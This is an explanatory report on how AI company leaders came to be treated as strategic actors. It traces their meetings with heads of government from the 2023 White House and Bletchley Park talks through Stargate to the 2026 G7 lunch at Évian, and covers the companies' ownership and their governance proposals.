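# AI company leaders, heads of government and central bankers: how AI executives came to be treated as strategic actors

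## Who are the people and institutions involved?

In photographs from the G7 summit at Évian-les-Bains, France, in June 2026, President Donald Trump sits between Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind. President Emmanuel Macron, the host, sits between Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. Axios' *New global order* compared the executives' treatment to that of national leaders.

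The G7 is a group of seven large industrial democracies (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) whose leaders meet every year. Presidents and prime ministers have always met business people, but AI executives gained access unusually fast. Governments were inviting them to consultations in 2023, and by 2026 they were joining the G7 leaders' working sessions. Over the same period, central banks began to study the companies' products as a possible risk to banks and markets. How much this matters depends on what the companies control, who owns them, and which officials they deal with, since a president and a central banker can offer them very different things.

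### What a frontier model is

The AI model behind a product such as ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn inputs such as questions into outputs such as answers. Developers set these numbers by training the model, not by writing them by hand. In training, a computer runs the model on text to predict what comes next, measures the error, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks, such as programming, where a computer can check the result.

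Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and frontier AI companies, or labs, are the companies that train them. Rivals catch up, so a company that stops training new models soon drops out of the group.

Few companies can pay for the many thousands of specialised chips, the data centers and the electricity that training needs. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. OpenAI has more than $665 billion in chip and data center commitments, according to a July report cited by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. These sums overstate the price of training any single model, because the contracts run for years and much of the capacity will go to answering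 customers' requests with existing models. Still, a newcomer would need investors willing to fund spending on a similar scale. When OpenAI (2026) announced a $122 billion fundraising round in March, it called lasting access to computing power its "strategic advantage". The company had an incentive to tell investors this, but its spending fits the claim.

Skilled researchers are scarce too. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, recounted that Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of its Gemini models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Google's next flagship model was months behind schedule at the time. Nolan does not show that the departures caused the delay, but the episode suggests that a rich company with plenty of chips can still fall behind.

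### The companies and the people who speak for them

OpenAI, which Altman runs, released ChatGPT in 2022 and remains a private company. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, described this arrangement in *Built to benefit everyone* after the company reorganised in October 2025. The foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the reorganisation, according to Sherwood News, but OpenAI has since sold shares to other investors, including Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank.

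The March funding round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and Deutscher put the reported valuation for a further round in November at $1.25 trillion. A press report summarised by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* put annualized revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) at roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's own expectations. OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in March and plans to list its shares in 2027.

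Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Amodei, one of its seven co-founders, is its chief executive. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) put the total proceeds at about $119.5 billion, including a private sale of shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies. The offering price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. By December 4 the shares were 45% above that price, which would value the company at nearly $2.2 trillion on the same number of shares.

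Very little of that ownership carries control. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares, while the co-founders keep control through a single special-class share, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which cites the prospectus Anthropic gave investors before the share sale. Amazon and Google have other leverage over the company. They rent it computing capacity under contracts that oblige it to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. They also resell Claude and sell competing models of their own. Cloud marketplaces, mainly those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Governments that deal with Amodei therefore face an executive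 whom outside shareholders cannot easily remove, but whose company could not operate for long without its suppliers.

Google DeepMind is the AI division of Google, which belongs to the listed company Alphabet. Google's Gemini app has more than 950 million monthly users. Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014. On August 5, 2026, after the summit, he handed over the daily running of the division to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Hassabis became the division's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a way to free Hassabis for the larger questions around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Pichai noted that Hassabis had already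 been "spending a lot of his time engaging externally". Google's best-known AI executive therefore no longer manages the people who build its models, and a leader who wanted a firm promise about those models would need to get it from Pichai.

Four other companies recur in these dealings:

- Elon Musk founded xAI, the developer of the Grok models. It has been part of his rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, since February 2026.
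- Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and holds a majority of the shareholder votes. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, went to Évian and posed with Macron for a formal photograph.
- Satya Nadella runs Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder. It invests in OpenAI and Anthropic and also builds its own models, in a division led by Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, as Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role* mentions.
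- Arthur Mensch runs Mistral AI, a private French company. A funding round in September 2025 valued it at €11.7 billion and made ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking machines, its largest shareholder.

The older companies still have far more revenue than the new ones. Microsoft took in about $280 billion in the year to June 2025, and Meta about $200 billion in 2025. Mistral is tiny compared with any of them, and it probably got its place at the summit more because of its nationality than its size.

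### Leaders, finance ministries and central banks

A head of state represents the country, and a head of government runs it. In Britain, Canada and Japan, a monarch is head of state and a prime minister governs. Germany and Italy have largely ceremonial presidents as heads of state. The American president does both jobs. The French president is head of state and shares the work of governing with a prime minister, but leads on foreign affairs. Only two of the seven national leaders at a G7 summit are therefore heads of state, although press accounts of the AI lunch often used that phrase for all of them. Companies usually have more reason to meet whoever governs, because that person can propose laws, direct ministries and decide what the state buys.

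A finance ministry, such as the US Treasury, handles taxes, public spending and government borrowing. A politician heads it and answers to the head of government. A central bank, such as the US Federal Reserve or the European Central Bank, issues the currency, sets short-term interest rates and lends to banks in an emergency. Many central banks also supervise commercial banks.

Most democracies keep their central banks at some distance from politicians because lower interest rates increase spending and jobs fairly soon, while the inflation they can cause arrives later, often after the next election. A government that set rates itself would be tempted to cut them before every vote. Businesses and workers would come to expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, leaving the country with higher inflation and no lasting gain in employment. Legislatures therefore give the decision to officials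 with long terms and a goal fixed in law. Members of the Federal Reserve's board serve for up to 14 years. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it.

This independence weakens democratic control, since unelected people make decisions that affect everybody's mortgage, and central bankers answer for it in regular hearings before legislators. Central banks are most independent in setting interest rates. Financial stability is the ability of banks, markets and payment systems to keep working through a shock. Central banks share the job of guarding it with finance ministries and other regulators, partly because a bank rescue may need taxpayers' money. AI companies affect a central bank's work mostly through this shared job. A central banker can tell commercial banks to prepare for what a new model makes possible, but normally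 has no authority to license the model or stop its sale.

The Financial Stability Board connects these authorities across borders. The G20, a wider group of large economies, set it up in 2009 after the global financial crisis. Based in Basel, Switzerland, it brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the European Union, along with international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Its staff and members look for weak points in the world's financial system, agree on recommendations and review one another's progress on them. The recommendations take effect when national authorities write them into their own rules. They are not legally binding, but members that fall behind face criticism from the others. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, became the board's chair in July 2025.

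### Access, influence and structural power

People often describe an executive who has met a president as powerful. The word can mean at least three things, which a village school can illustrate.

Access is the chance to put one's case directly to a decision-maker, whatever the outcome. A parent who gets ten minutes with the head teacher to complain about a planned ban on phones has access. A party has influence when its intervention changes a decision. If the parent's complaint leads the head teacher to allow phones at lunchtime instead of banning them all day, the parent has had influence. Structural power comes from controlling something others depend on, and it works without any request. If a single bus company serves the village, the school will fit its opening hours to the timetable, even if nobody at the company knows the school exists.

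Access, influence and structural power each need their own kind of evidence. A photograph or a visitors' log is enough to establish access. Influence is much harder to show because it requires some idea of what the decision-maker would have done anyway; the head teacher may have been planning the lunchtime exception all along. Early drafts, minutes and the timing of a change can help. Evidence of structural power comes from what people do in advance and how hard it would be for them to manage without the supplier. Altman's separate meetings with national leaders at Évian are clear evidence of access. According to Axios, he heard repeatedly there that countries want AI companies as dependable partners. This hints at dependence, but a polite remark at a summit is weak evidence of it.

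### What makes a company a strategic actor

A strategic actor is a party whose choices governments must plan around. A company qualifies if it controls something that states cannot soon replace, can decide who gets it, and might act in ways that lead states to change their plans in advance.

Salesforce is far from being a strategic actor. It sells software for keeping track of customers. A ministry that relied on it would find switching slow and annoying, but could buy alternatives from Microsoft, Oracle or SAP. A government is very unlikely to redraw its industrial policy because of Salesforce's next decision. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, still sat beside Macron, so the seating is weak evidence of a company's strategic importance.

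An arms maker is a closer comparison. Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 fighter, and an air force organised around the aircraft would need many years to replace it. But Lockheed does not choose the buyers. The US government expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme after Turkey took delivery of a Russian air-defence system in July 2019. Foreign states that plan around the F-35 are therefore mostly trying to predict what the US government will do.

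A frontier AI company has more freedom than Lockheed to choose its customers. It can sell a model to anyone who pays, or limit it to selected organisations, a practice known as restricted release. The law limits that freedom, as Altman acknowledged at Évian when he told the leaders that OpenAI "will be governed by the laws of the United States". A government that lost access to one company's model, such as Claude, could switch to OpenAI or Google with some disruption. If it lost all the American frontier models at once, it would have to use weaker ones, because the cost and staffing needs would prevent it from quickly building an equivalent.

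*AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) described growing calls in Europe for "tech sovereignty", the ability to run important technology without relying on foreign suppliers. These calls are weaker evidence that states are changing their plans than spending on a substitute would be, and they express worry about the American government as well as American companies. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, called the companies at Évian "quasi-diplomatic players", and an article for the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto described their executives as "increasingly indispensable". The first phrase concerns the access the hosts gave the companies, while the second is a claim about dependence. That claim holds better for the frontier companies as a group than for any one of them. It also holds better for most countries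 than for the United States, which can give these companies legal orders, or France, which can fall back on Mistral.

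## How did AI executives gain access to heads of government?

Sam Altman met Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, on April 10, 2023, a little over four months after ChatGPT's release. The visit was part of a 17-city tour to promote AI and OpenAI's business, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI’s Altman Talks Up Machine Learning on Global Tour* (2023). Within four weeks, the White House had called in Altman and three other chief executives. By early June, Altman had also met the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Spain.

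The table lists the main occasions from then until March 2026. Leaders asked mostly about the dangers of AI at first, and mostly about investment from 2025.

| Date | Host and executives | Format | What the host wanted | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 4, 2023 | US Vice President Kamala Harris; heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft | Closed meeting at the White House | Safe products and more openness | Official readout |
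| May 24, 2023 | UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak; heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Meeting at Downing Street | Help with safety research and regulation | Joint statement |
| July 21, 2023 | President Joe Biden; seven companies | Private meeting and public announcement | Promises on testing, security and labelling | Eight voluntary commitments |
| November 1–2, 2023 | Sunak; ten AI developers | Summit at Bletchley Park, then a public interview of Elon Musk | Cooperation on testing models | Declaration by 28 countries; separate statement on testing |
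| January 21, 2025 | President Donald Trump; leaders of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank | Televised White House announcement | Investment in the United States | Stargate, a $500 billion building plan |
| February 10–11, 2025 | President Emmanuel Macron, with India as co-chair; AI executives among the guests | Summit in Paris | Investment and wider use of AI | Investment pledges; a statement that the US and UK refused to sign |
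| September 4, 2025 | Trump; Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai, Satya Nadella and others | White House dinner, partly televised | Investment figures | Spoken spending pledges |
| February 2026 | Prime Minister Narendra Modi; Altman, Dario Amodei, Pichai and others | Summit in New Delhi | Wider use of AI, especially in poorer countries | Declaration by dozens of countries |

### Questions about danger

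White House officials invited chief executives to a May 2023 meeting on AI, citing Biden's "expectation that companies like yours must make sure their products are safe" before release, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Google, Microsoft CEOs called to AI meeting at White House* (2023). Ten officials, including the national security adviser and the commerce secretary, met with four chief executives. The White House readout (2023) lists three main topics: openness about AI systems, ways to check that they are safe, and protection against attackers. Biden dropped by and told the executives, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger", according to an Associated Press report carried by Beaver County Radio, *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* (2023).

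The executives promised little beyond further talks. All four companies declined to answer detailed questions about the meeting, according to Fox Business' *Tech companies silent on details of AI meeting with Biden, Harris*, so the public account comes almost entirely from the White House.

Twelve days later, Altman testified before Congress that a new government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licences.

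At their meeting on May 24, Sunak and the three chief executives went further into the same subject, discussing risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", meaning threats to humanity's survival, according to the joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The executives also agreed to work closely with a new government taskforce on advanced models, which had £100 million in initial funding. This commitment was more specific than what the White House had obtained, though the statement did not say what the companies would provide.

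Altman's tour took place at the same time as these meetings. He planned the tour himself, but press accounts rarely record which side asked for a particular meeting. Goldenberg (2023), in *OpenAI boss 'heartened' by talks with world leaders*, described its purpose as promoting OpenAI, while Altman spoke of the leaders' "urgency" about very large risks. In two weeks in June, he visited ten countries and met Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi and South Korean President Yoon Suk-yeol, according to Foreign Policy's *OpenAI’s CEO Goes on a Diplomatic Charm Offensive* (2023). He also joined a conference in Beijing by video and called for more exchanges between Chinese and American researchers.

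Altman had a commercial interest in the rules he was discussing. While the European Union was writing its AI Act, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, but he soon withdrew the warning. Perrigo (2023) used freedom-of-information requests to show, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, that the company had been asking European officials since 2022 to keep general-purpose systems out of the law's "high risk" category, which carried the strictest duties.

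### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, Biden announced promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the seven companies undertook to:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts;
- share information about managing risks with one another, governments, academics and civil society;
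- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and disloyal staff;
- help outsiders find and report security flaws;
- develop watermarks or other ways to show users that AI made a piece of content;
- publish their systems' capabilities, limits and suitable uses;
- give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

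The White House set no deadlines or penalties and named nobody to check compliance. Some of the promises also described existing practice. OpenAI, for example, had brought in outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The last commitment was roughly what companies were already telling investors they would do.

Few of the best-known chief executives attended the White House meeting that yielded the most specific promises of the year. *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) lists Amodei for Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman for Inflection, but OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, instead of Altman, and Google and Meta sent their heads of global affairs instead of Pichai and Zuckerberg.

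The short list of voluntary commitments that seven companies had accepted became a starting point for American and international policy. Eight more companies signed up that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple brought the total to 16 in July 2024. When it announced Apple's decision in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), the White House said that Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had built on the commitments. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said much the same of the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, according to Kraus's *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025). The White House had also consulted 20 other governments about the commitments. Both the order and the code were easier to drop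 than a law would have been.

### Bletchley Park and the Musk interview

Sunak wanted Britain to lead the international discussion, and in November 2023 he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Matt Clifford, who helped to organise the event for Sunak, wrote that there would be around 100 attendees and that only companies "building the most powerful models" would get corporate places, according to UKTN (2023). Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Musk attended, along with Harris and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

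On the first day 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. On the second day a smaller group without China issued a statement on testing. That statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, then those of ten developers, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, has separate headings for "country support" and "company support", with praise from Hassabis and Amodei under the second.

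The statement is weaker than the "ground-breaking plan" officials called it. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outsiders test frontier models, and everyone present shared an "ambition" to cooperate. The statement did not oblige developers to hand over their models or to delay releasing one that did badly in testing. The more durable result was probably the AI Safety Institute, which Britain set up to do the testing and which gave the state some expertise of its own.

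That evening Sunak interviewed Musk for 40 minutes at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London. British officials had "crowed for days" about getting Musk to attend, according to *'Fireside chat' Musk on charm setting as Sunak becomes talkshow host* (Stacey, 2023). Musk told Sunak that regulation would be "annoying" but that "having a referee is a good thing", and thanked him for inviting China (Seal, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*). Reporters sat at the back and could not ask questions, according to the New Statesman's *Sunak’s softball interview with Elon Musk was embarrassing to watch* (2023).

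Musk's platform, X, carried his conversation with Sunak. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill, who writes for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, judged the summit a success within narrow aims but asked whether Sunak had needed to give Musk so much control over the framing. Gill also noted that Sunak didn't challenge Musk's predictions about the end of work. Sunak was now seeking Musk's approval, whereas six months earlier American officials had asked executives to account for their products.

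### Stargate and the turn to investment

Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI within hours. The next day he appeared in the Roosevelt Room of the White House with Altman, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank. Biden had warned Altman and other AI executives about "enormous danger" in the same room 20 months earlier.

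The four men were there to announce Stargate, a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in data centers and other infrastructure for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately (OpenAI, *Announcing The Stargate Project*, 2025). SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations. The other initial shareholders were Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) offered no public money but promised to use "emergency declarations" to help the partners build their own power supplies.

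Each executive gave Trump credit. Altman told him that "we wouldn't be able to do this without you", and Son said the partners would not have gone ahead had Trump lost the election. These statements are poor evidence of what caused the project. *Trump holds first news conference, announcing major AI investment* (Boak and Miller, 2025) pointed out that the plan dated from 2024 and that construction had already started, and Ellison mentioned at the event that buildings were going up in Texas. Trump may have had more effect on the advertised sum. Son recalled promising him $100 billion in December, being told to "go for $200", and coming back with $500 billion.

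The project has progressed since then, but the progress is hard to measure against that number. Builders broke ground in June 2026 on a $16 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle (Obando, 2026, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*). The same month, OpenAI was in talks to lease a 10-gigawatt campus on federal land in Ohio that could cost at least $500 billion by itself, according to The News International's *OpenAI eyes major Ohio data center deal with Nvidia support* (2026). Ten gigawatts is about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. In August, OpenAI leased a campus of that size from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). A month earlier, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), which summarised an American trade publication, had described the project as facing serious risks.

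The Paris summit of February 2025 also shifted attention from safety to investment. Macron's government called it the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the name, and it ended with investment pledges of more than €100 billion. The American vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Amodei, one of the guests, later called the summit a missed opportunity to deal with the risks. That June, the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that, by Kraus's count, did not contain the word "safety".

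An executive's investment pledge can be a public courtesy to a president as much as a business plan. At a White House dinner on September 4, 2025, Trump asked his guests in turn how much they would spend in the United States. Zuckerberg answered at least $600 billion through 2028, and a microphone later caught him telling Trump that he had not been sure which number the president wanted.

### Suppliers of national capability

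AI executives presented themselves as suppliers of something the state needed before governments treated them that way. In January 2025, OpenAI called Stargate a "strategic capability" for national security. In a policy paper that June, OpenAI (2025) recalled standing with Trump at the White House and described a contest between "democratic AI" and an autocratic Chinese version. A company that wants permits and electricity for its data centers has an obvious reason to describe them this way.

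Governments also became customers of the AI companies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and foreign governments were making their own agreements with the companies. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Modi's government presented AI chiefly as a tool for development and asked how poorer countries could get more access to it. Altman, Amodei and Pichai attended partly as potential suppliers. Four months later, AI executives joined the G7 leaders at Évian.

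AI executives warned about AI, supplied it and invested in it, and these roles overlapped. Amodei continued to warn about dangerous models while Anthropic sold its own models to the military, and Stargate's founders were both investors and prospective suppliers.

### Why access grew

Rising capability best explains how access began. Heads of government had little to do with OpenAI before ChatGPT and met Altman within months of its release. In May 2023 Anthropic was a small start-up with little revenue, yet Amodei sat at the White House with the heads of Google and Microsoft. The obvious reason is Anthropic's models, which also fit Clifford's rule for Bletchley. But capability cannot explain everyone's treatment. Musk's xAI had not released a model when Sunak interviewed him, and neither Oracle nor SoftBank trains frontier models.

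Growing capability does not explain why the conversation changed either. Leaders who had called executives in because the technology looked dangerous asked less about danger in 2025 than in 2023, even though models were much stronger and they had more reason to ask.

Money explains that change better. Neither the White House readout nor the Downing Street statement of May 2023 mentions what the companies planned to spend, while spending dominated the Stargate event and the September dinner. Large building plans also gave companies more reason to seek out politicians, since a company that wants several gigawatts of electricity may need far more favours from a president than one that sells a chatbot. OpenAI told the US Commerce Department in late 2024 that planning and permitting "can be lengthy and complex", according to Boak and Miller.

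Competition with China gave American leaders a public reason to grant those favours. At the Stargate event, Trump said that "China is a competitor" and "we want it to be in this country." But the role of this competition is easy to overstate. Kraus pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model set off record losses in Nvidia's shares in January 2025. The sell-off came six days after the Stargate announcement and cannot have prompted it. In 2023 Sunak had wanted China included in the discussions. Rivalry among Western countries also mattered. France joined Germany and Italy in opposing strict EU rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, more than a year before Trump's return, and Kraus linked the French position to Macron's support for start-ups such as Mistral.

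Leaders' wish for publicity explains why they appeared in public with AI executives more than why they met them at all. Trump was open about this motive, telling reporters that he let some investors announce their plans alone but preferred to join the announcement when he knew the people and they were "so highly respected". Sunak got television coverage of driverless cars and possible cancer cures, which Gill thought would have pleased him. Publicity is a weaker explanation for the White House meeting of May 2023, which took place behind closed doors and included the national security adviser.

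The companies also sought access themselves. Altman organised the 2023 tour, which Quartz saw as an attempt to shape the debate about regulation. He began another in early 2025, with stops planned in Tokyo, New Delhi, Dubai and Germany (Rai, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman heads for another world tour as AI race tightens*). After the May 2023 meeting, the companies asked the White House for another on cybersecurity and got it. Five days after the July commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a joint industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described as possibly the first true AI lobby. Many start-ups and investors wanted to attend Bletchley, but Clifford turned them away because they did not build the strongest models.

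AI executives therefore probably gained access to heads of government in 2023 because of what their systems could do, and outreach helped Altman in particular to meet them so often. Investment then changed what leaders wanted from the executives, and the change of US president made it much easier for leaders to stop asking about safety. The last two causes cannot be cleanly separated, because Stargate and Trump's second term began within a day of each other.

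### What a list of meetings leaves out

Any chronology of these meetings depends on what participants chose to publish, such as the host's readout or the guest's photographs. Quartz observed that Altman's social media feed in June 2023 was full of pictures with national leaders, but such pictures don't record declined requests or tense phone calls. Nobody knows how many private meetings are missing. A longer list for 2025 than for 2023 could reflect more meetings, more press interest in the same number, or both.

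Meetings with famous people also get disproportionate attention. Sunak's 40 minutes with Musk drew far more comment than the testing statement issued the same day. In July 2023 Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders about AI, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023). Histories of the period seldom mention that meeting, which makes the companies' access look more exclusive than it was. A fair test would compare AI executives' access with that of the heads of banks, oil companies and arms makers, who have met presidents for decades, often without cameras.

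Some of the most consequential contact took place below the level of leaders. Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, and the company sent a seven-page paper that September. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out an amendment the company had opposed. The meeting and the paper became public because the journalist Billy Perrigo requested the documents.

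## What happened when AI executives met the G7 leaders in 2026?

The AI executives joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch at Évian-les-Bains on June 17, 2026, the last day of the summit. It began at 1:55 p.m. and lasted about 110 minutes, according to *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). Kirton (2026) pointed out in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that G7 leaders had given business people a formal summit session only once before, when President Nicolas Sarkozy invited internet executives to Deauville in 2011.

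Five days before the lunch, the US government had ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its newest models, and the company had taken the models offline. The other leaders were therefore meeting both the companies whose models they wanted and the government that could block their access.

### The guests and their treatment

Macron invited Altman personally, and Macron's office released a guest list before the summit, according to *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve companies took part. Five were American or American-owned: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The others were Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan, Synthesia from Britain and Sarvam AI from India, a guest country.

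Every G7 member thus had a company represented, though most of these companies do not train frontier models. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, took the list as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States. That is plausible, but the host may also have invited a company from each country simply out of courtesy.

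Trump brought Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Lutnick's department administers export controls, so executives could raise complaints about them directly with the official responsible.

Amodei, whose company was in open dispute with the Trump administration, sat beside Macron and opposite Trump. The National (2026) reported that several executives also met Macron one-to-one. According to Axios, Amodei, Altman and Wang each posed with Macron in front of a French flag, in the chair where a visiting president or prime minister usually sits. The French hosts chose these arrangements, which gave the executives access and prestige but no say in the summit's decisions.

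### What is on the record

Journalists could not attend the lunch, so the public record consists mainly of Macron's closing statement, the Japanese readout, remarks by European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, and excerpts from Altman's speech. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) mentions that OpenAI released the excerpts itself. Altman is the most quoted executive from the lunch partly because his company chose and released these quotations.

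Amodei's and Hassabis's remarks reached the public through reporters. Axios confirmed some of their words, and anonymous sources supplied others. POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) drew on interviews and readouts from five attendees, one of whom shared detailed notes. According to those accounts, China came up several times, and Trump talked about the ceasefire with Iran and about an uncle who had been an engineer at MIT.

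Executives gave different accounts of how much the participants agreed on. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that there was "a coalescing" around a forum for safety standards, which Altman had just proposed. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, described a vaguer agreement, telling the Associated Press, "I think the consensus was we need something."

It is also unclear how directly anyone raised the order against Anthropic. Mensch told POLITICO that the group did not address it "head-on" and instead talked about the interdependence of supply chains. According to Chan, when a reporter asked Macron whether the others had pressed Trump for access, Macron said he had made a forceful plea for the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. The two accounts can both be true if Macron spoke in general terms at the lunch or raised the matter with Trump elsewhere.

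### Three proposals

Amodei asked the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over advanced AI, meaning that democracies should stay united against authoritarian governments. Two people told CNBC that he and Hassabis both called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules (Constantin, 2026). Amodei reportedly also wanted the coalition to control access to the technology and isolate common adversaries such as China.

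Anthropic had a commercial interest in such an agreement. If the allies agreed on who could use the strongest models and under what safeguards, the US government would have less reason to stop Anthropic from selling to those countries. Allied governments that felt sure of their supply might also spend less on domestic competitors. But Anthropic would lose any sales in countries the coalition shut out.

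Hassabis was more specific about the institution he wanted. He asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, and reportedly described it as a technical body, backed by the leading labs, that could revise its standards every quarter. Frequent revision makes sense because a test designed for one generation of models may miss what the next can do. A shared standards body would also suit Google, which sells AI in most of the world and would rather pass one set of tests than many. Alphabet can afford to repeat the tests four times a year more easily than a start-up can, and if the labs back the body, they will probably help write its tests.

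Altman proposed an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of models' capabilities and risks, and give governments a place to cooperate. He told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", and added that technologists have no "special wisdom about humanity".

Altman's proposal was less strict than the licensing agency he had asked Congress for in 2023. The forum he described at Évian would test and analyse models, and his published remarks do not mention any power to stop a release. Lehane's later explanation also brought the plan closer to the other two. He said that the United States would lead the process and that standards would be a "pathway" to "continued access to the frontier models". If many governments accepted the same test, passing it would give OpenAI access to their markets.

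All three men wanted governments to act soon and democracies to act together, and they expected the United States to lead. They thought time was short. Altman expected systems of "astonishing power" within a year or two, Amodei reportedly gave a similar timescale for models that outperform people at everything, and Hassabis spoke of three to five years.

Their main disagreement was over who should get the technology. Amodei wanted a group of allies to control it. Altman said that once guardrails are in place "we must err toward human liberty", and that everyone on Earth should benefit. He also warned that fear of AI could become an excuse to concentrate power. Each position partly fits the company's business. Anthropic was already limiting its strongest model to selected organisations, while OpenAI sold to a mass market and was looking for more users. But both men have argued along these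 lines in public for years, and nobody can tell from a lunch speech whether their convictions or their business interests came first.

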